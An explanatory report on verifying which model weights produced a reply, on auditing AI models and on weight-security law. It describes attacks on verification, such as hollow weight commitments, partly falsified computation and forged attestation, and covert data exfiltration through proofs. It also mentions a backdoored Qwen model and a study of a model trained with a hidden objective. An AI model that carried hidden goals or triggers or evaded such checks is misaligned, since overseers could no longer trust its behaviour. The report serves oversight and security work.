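Cryptographic proofs let customers check that a reply came from a particular set of weights without having those weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value tied to the weights. With each reply, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce that reply to the customer's prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing else about the weights.

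Until recently, such proofs seemed impractically slow. *DiFR* cites about 2,646 seconds per token for one system on LLaMA-2-7B, and 803 seconds per forward pass for another, zkLLM, on LLaMA-2-13B. It also repeats an estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days for a 2,000-token reply. That estimate assumes a separate pass for every token, although a single pass can cover a whole passage.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a newer system that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Based on Sable's speed, zkLLM would take roughly half a second per token on the 13-billion-parameter model. Some of the apparent progress since 2024 therefore comes from counting differently, but the real improvement is still large.

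| System | Model | Hardware | Measured speed | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 32 processor threads | 104 seconds for 16 tokens | 6.5 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Not given | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 51 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 110 tokens per second | 0.009 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 seconds |

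The DeepProve figure comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). It looks worse than it is because proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4. The VerInf figure comes from Anthropic's report on FlashProve, a competing system, as described in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a research prototype with public code, on 2 November. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a commitment to Maverick's weights takes about 39 minutes to produce and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.

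Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents:

$0.064 ÷ 4,096 × 1,000,000 ≈ $16 per million tokens

This implies a price of about $2.50 per hour for the accelerator. At that price, FlashProve would cost about $6 per million tokens. FlashProve is cheaper even though Maverick is much larger, partly because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

Compared with ordinary serving, this is still a lot of computing. FlashProve took 72 to 94 times as much accelerator time as vLLM needed to process the same text, so proving even 1 percent of requests would add up to 94 percent to that part of the bill. But an auditor doesn't need proofs for 1 percent of all traffic. If a provider substitutes 5 percent of its replies, 60 randomly chosen proofs have a

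1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

chance of covering at least one substituted reply, for which the provider could not produce a valid proof. At 110 tokens per second, 60 requests of 1,024 tokens take a single H100 less than ten minutes. This makes proofs far more practical for spot checks than for every customer's every question. The provider must record its replies before it learns which ones the auditor will pick.

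### What a valid proof leaves open

FlashProve and Sable prove the output of an integer version of a model. Commercial services calculate with fractions, so the two versions can disagree. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model preferred a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. At the lower rate, and if the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout only

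0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09 percent of the time

As expected, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model at every position. A provider would have to serve the integer model or accept a looser check, which also allows a dishonest provider more freedom. Serving the integer model may be acceptable, because Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge exam and on school mathematics problems.

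FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and doesn't check random sampling. By default, each proof covers one generated token. Ticong writes that checking every token of a reply made no measurable difference to speed.

Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid the integer problem by proving random pieces of the calculation that actually ran, within a tolerance for rounding. If half of the work in some category is false, the chance that 105 random pieces all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, which is small enough to protect against a provider that retries 2⁶⁴ times to get pieces that miss the false work. The system rejected all 13 kinds of cheating in its main test. But at the default setting, a provider could falsify just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about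 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as the reply, so Song also relies on proving no more than 1 percent of replies.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further by having the provider commit to every intermediate result, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveal the values along a few randomly chosen paths through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. The method's security depends on an assumption about how internal values differ between models, so it is less well supported than the security of a cryptographic proof. The method also reveals some of the weights.

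A valid proof can still mislead. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider could commit to weights that fit a large architecture but are mostly zeros or simple patterns, so the computation is trivial. The proof would still be valid, because the committed weights did produce the reply. A commitment is therefore meaningful only if someone connects it to a known model. Anyone can do this for an open model by recomputing Sable's commitment from the published file. For a closed model, evaluators could demand proofs during their tests to tie their results to one commitment, and customers could later check for the same commitment.

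Sable's proofs can leak a closed model's weights because they aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, but their size is awkward for a developer that limits outgoing data. About 53,000 proofs of 18.78 MB add up to 1 TB, the size of the model in the earlier example. These proofs also contain random numbers, which an intruder might be able to replace with stolen data.

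Attested hardware adds much less overhead than cryptographic proofs. Song cites measurements in which confidential mode on an H100 reduced throughput by 2.9 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4 percent with one. It works with ordinary floating-point calculation and long conversations. The attested measurement has to include the weights as well as the software, or the approved program could load a different model. A provider with physical access could also extract a chip's signing key and forge the attestation report. This risk is probably acceptable for most customers, but an auditor who suspects the provider has more reason to require proofs.

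### What auditors can learn about a model's behaviour

An auditor can use queries alone to measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, makes mistakes or fails to resist known tricks. This tests the whole service, including its filters, and requires no special trust. But it reveals little about how the model responds to inputs the auditor didn't think of. The Qwen backdoor showed that a model can behave normally until it receives a particular trigger.

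A developer can give auditors internal access without handing over the model's weights. It may show them the full reasoning behind an answer, let them test a version without safeguards, or provide activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes. Auditors can then find out whether a model refuses because it lacks dangerous knowledge or because a filter stops it. They can also check whether its reasoning mentions that it is being tested.

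An auditor with the weights can retrain the model to see what it can do, search mathematically for harmful inputs, and run any new method without asking the developer for a tool. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need this kind of access and documents about how the developer trained the model.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that auditors do better when they can do more than query a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. The experiment included only one model and one team without deeper access, so it doesn't establish a success rate. The training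 data also helped a great deal, and auditors with only the weights might have done worse than those three teams.

Deeper access creates new routes for theft. Detailed scores helped customers recover a model's last layer, and full reasoning is what distillers want most. Activations are also very large. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 produces

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB per token

so an auditor who studied a million tokens could legitimately take away 1.3 TB, as much as the weights of a large model. A calculation of how each weight affects an answer (a gradient) gives one number per weight and can be larger than the model file itself. An upload limit can't separate such an audit from a theft by volume alone.

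### Bringing the audit to the weights

It is safer for auditors to send their tests to the model and take away only the results. If they work on the developer's premises, on machines the developer controls, the developer could watch them, learn the test questions and prepare the model for the next audit. Auditors with secret questions about biological weapons would also be reluctant to load them onto the developer's computers.

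A trusted execution environment can protect both the developer's model and the auditor's test. Each party sends in its material encrypted, approves the program that will run, and releases its decryption key only after the hardware reports that this program is running. The program then outputs an agreed result, such as a score.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built such a system and described it in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They ran standard tests on a small version of Llama 3.1 in a cloud enclave without an accelerator. The hardware then signed a statement linking the score to the model, test and code. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on an NVIDIA accelerator. The pilot used a small public model instead of Claude, and harmless questions instead of a secret test.

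These trials show that the exchange of keys and results works, but they are weaker evidence that a difficult audit would fit inside an enclave. A fixed exam is the easiest case, since both sides can read the program beforehand. A researcher looking for a hidden goal writes new code after each result, and the developer would have to check every program for ways to smuggle out weights. Even an approved score can leak a little information, so the two sides would also have to limit how many results leave the enclave.

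*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest level applies to audits of limited duration, and the highest requires continuous checks that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. These levels would help because "independently audited" can currently mean a week of queries or months of access to internal systems.

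### The legal duties in December 2026

The European Union has the most detailed rules on securing weights. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. These are roughly the attackers SL3 addresses. The company writes its own security framework and mostly checks its own compliance, though the code lists outside security reviews and red-teaming as ways to check it. The European Commission's AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model, while the public may get only a summary.

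The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. That month it sent requests about security practices. The answers go to the Commission, so customers don't learn from them how well a company protects its weights.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering. A company may remove details that would endanger its security or trade secrets. The law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't require an outside audit, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties if a company breaks its own framework.

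SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. Theft of weights counts as a serious incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company that discovered a foreign government had copied its best model could have no duty to report it under that provision.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. According to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), developers had to register from November. Like California's law, the act relies on a framework that the developer writes and publishes, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports. Neither law requires an independent auditor to confirm that the promised security measures are in place.

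Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. How much these audits reveal about weight security will depend on the standard auditors use. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can confirm that the company follows it, even if the framework is weak. Audits against RAND's SL3 controls would let customers and officials compare companies.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that follows it would at least have an outsider review its controls, possibly before the Illinois audits begin, but the auditor would presumably report to the company's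 board rather than the public.

The company would normally choose and pay that auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats this as a risk, since an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and discusses alternatives. A regulator could reduce the risk by assigning auditors itself, or by having a second firm repeat part of the work. Both would give more people access to a developer's most sensitive systems, so the auditors would also need to be vetted and monitored.
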